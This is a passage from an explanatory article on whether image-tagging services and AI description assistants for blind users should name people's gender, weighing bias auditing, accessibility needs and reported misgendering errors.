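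Withholding gender words also makes some kinds of bias harder to audit. Because Google's service still labelled people by gender, Schwemmer and colleagues could show that it recognised women less often than men. Nobody could repeat that comparison on a service that calls everyone a "person". Outsiders can still test role tags with parallel images, or with photographs of people whose gender they know from another source. But they have to supply the gender information themselves, which is difficult for a large collection and raises the same objections if they guess from appearance. Asking volunteers to state their own gender would avoid guessing but limit the size of the test.

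Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends partly on the use. A social media company might drop certain tags to avoid stereotyping people, while the developer of a tool for blind users might decide that leaving groups out does more harm than an occasional wrong tag. If a photo search system removed gender words from its tags, someone searching for "female surgeon" couldn't use those tags to find a photo of one, even when the surgeon had described herself that way.

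### Practice in newer assistants

The companies' announcements did not set an industry-wide rule. Amazon's Rekognition still predicted "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021, according to Hanley and colleagues, and Microsoft's captioning service appeared to name gender in some cases but not others. Google's 2020 change and Microsoft's 2022 change applied to particular developer tools, so they don't show what all of those companies' products do in 2026. Recent open models also vary widely in how often their captions name a gender.

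Blind people can now also get descriptions from general-purpose assistants. The JAWS screen reader has a feature that uses Claude and ChatGPT to describe pictures, documents and whole screens, according to *AI in Action*, a guide from the charity Henshaws. Any rule about gender therefore has to cover free-form sentences as well as fixed tags.

At least one such assistant, Be My AI, does name gender. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of its blind and low-vision users, found that the assistant described people as "woman" or "man" and added their apparent age, hair and ethnicity. Participants valued the detail, but three reported wrong genders. In one case, the assistant apparently mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair, and in another, the woman's hair really was short. These reports don't give an error rate, and the misleading cue was part of the person's appearance, unlike in the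 snowboarder-man error.

An assistant that can answer questions could begin with "a person" and visible details. It could use a gender word if the person pictured had supplied one, and otherwise give its impression only when the user asked. Participants in the study by Stangl and colleagues wanted to be able to request descriptions in this way. The assistant would also have to make clear that its impression was a guess, which is difficult. Facebook tried reporting its confidence in each tag but dropped the idea because users found the information cumbersome and hard to interpret.
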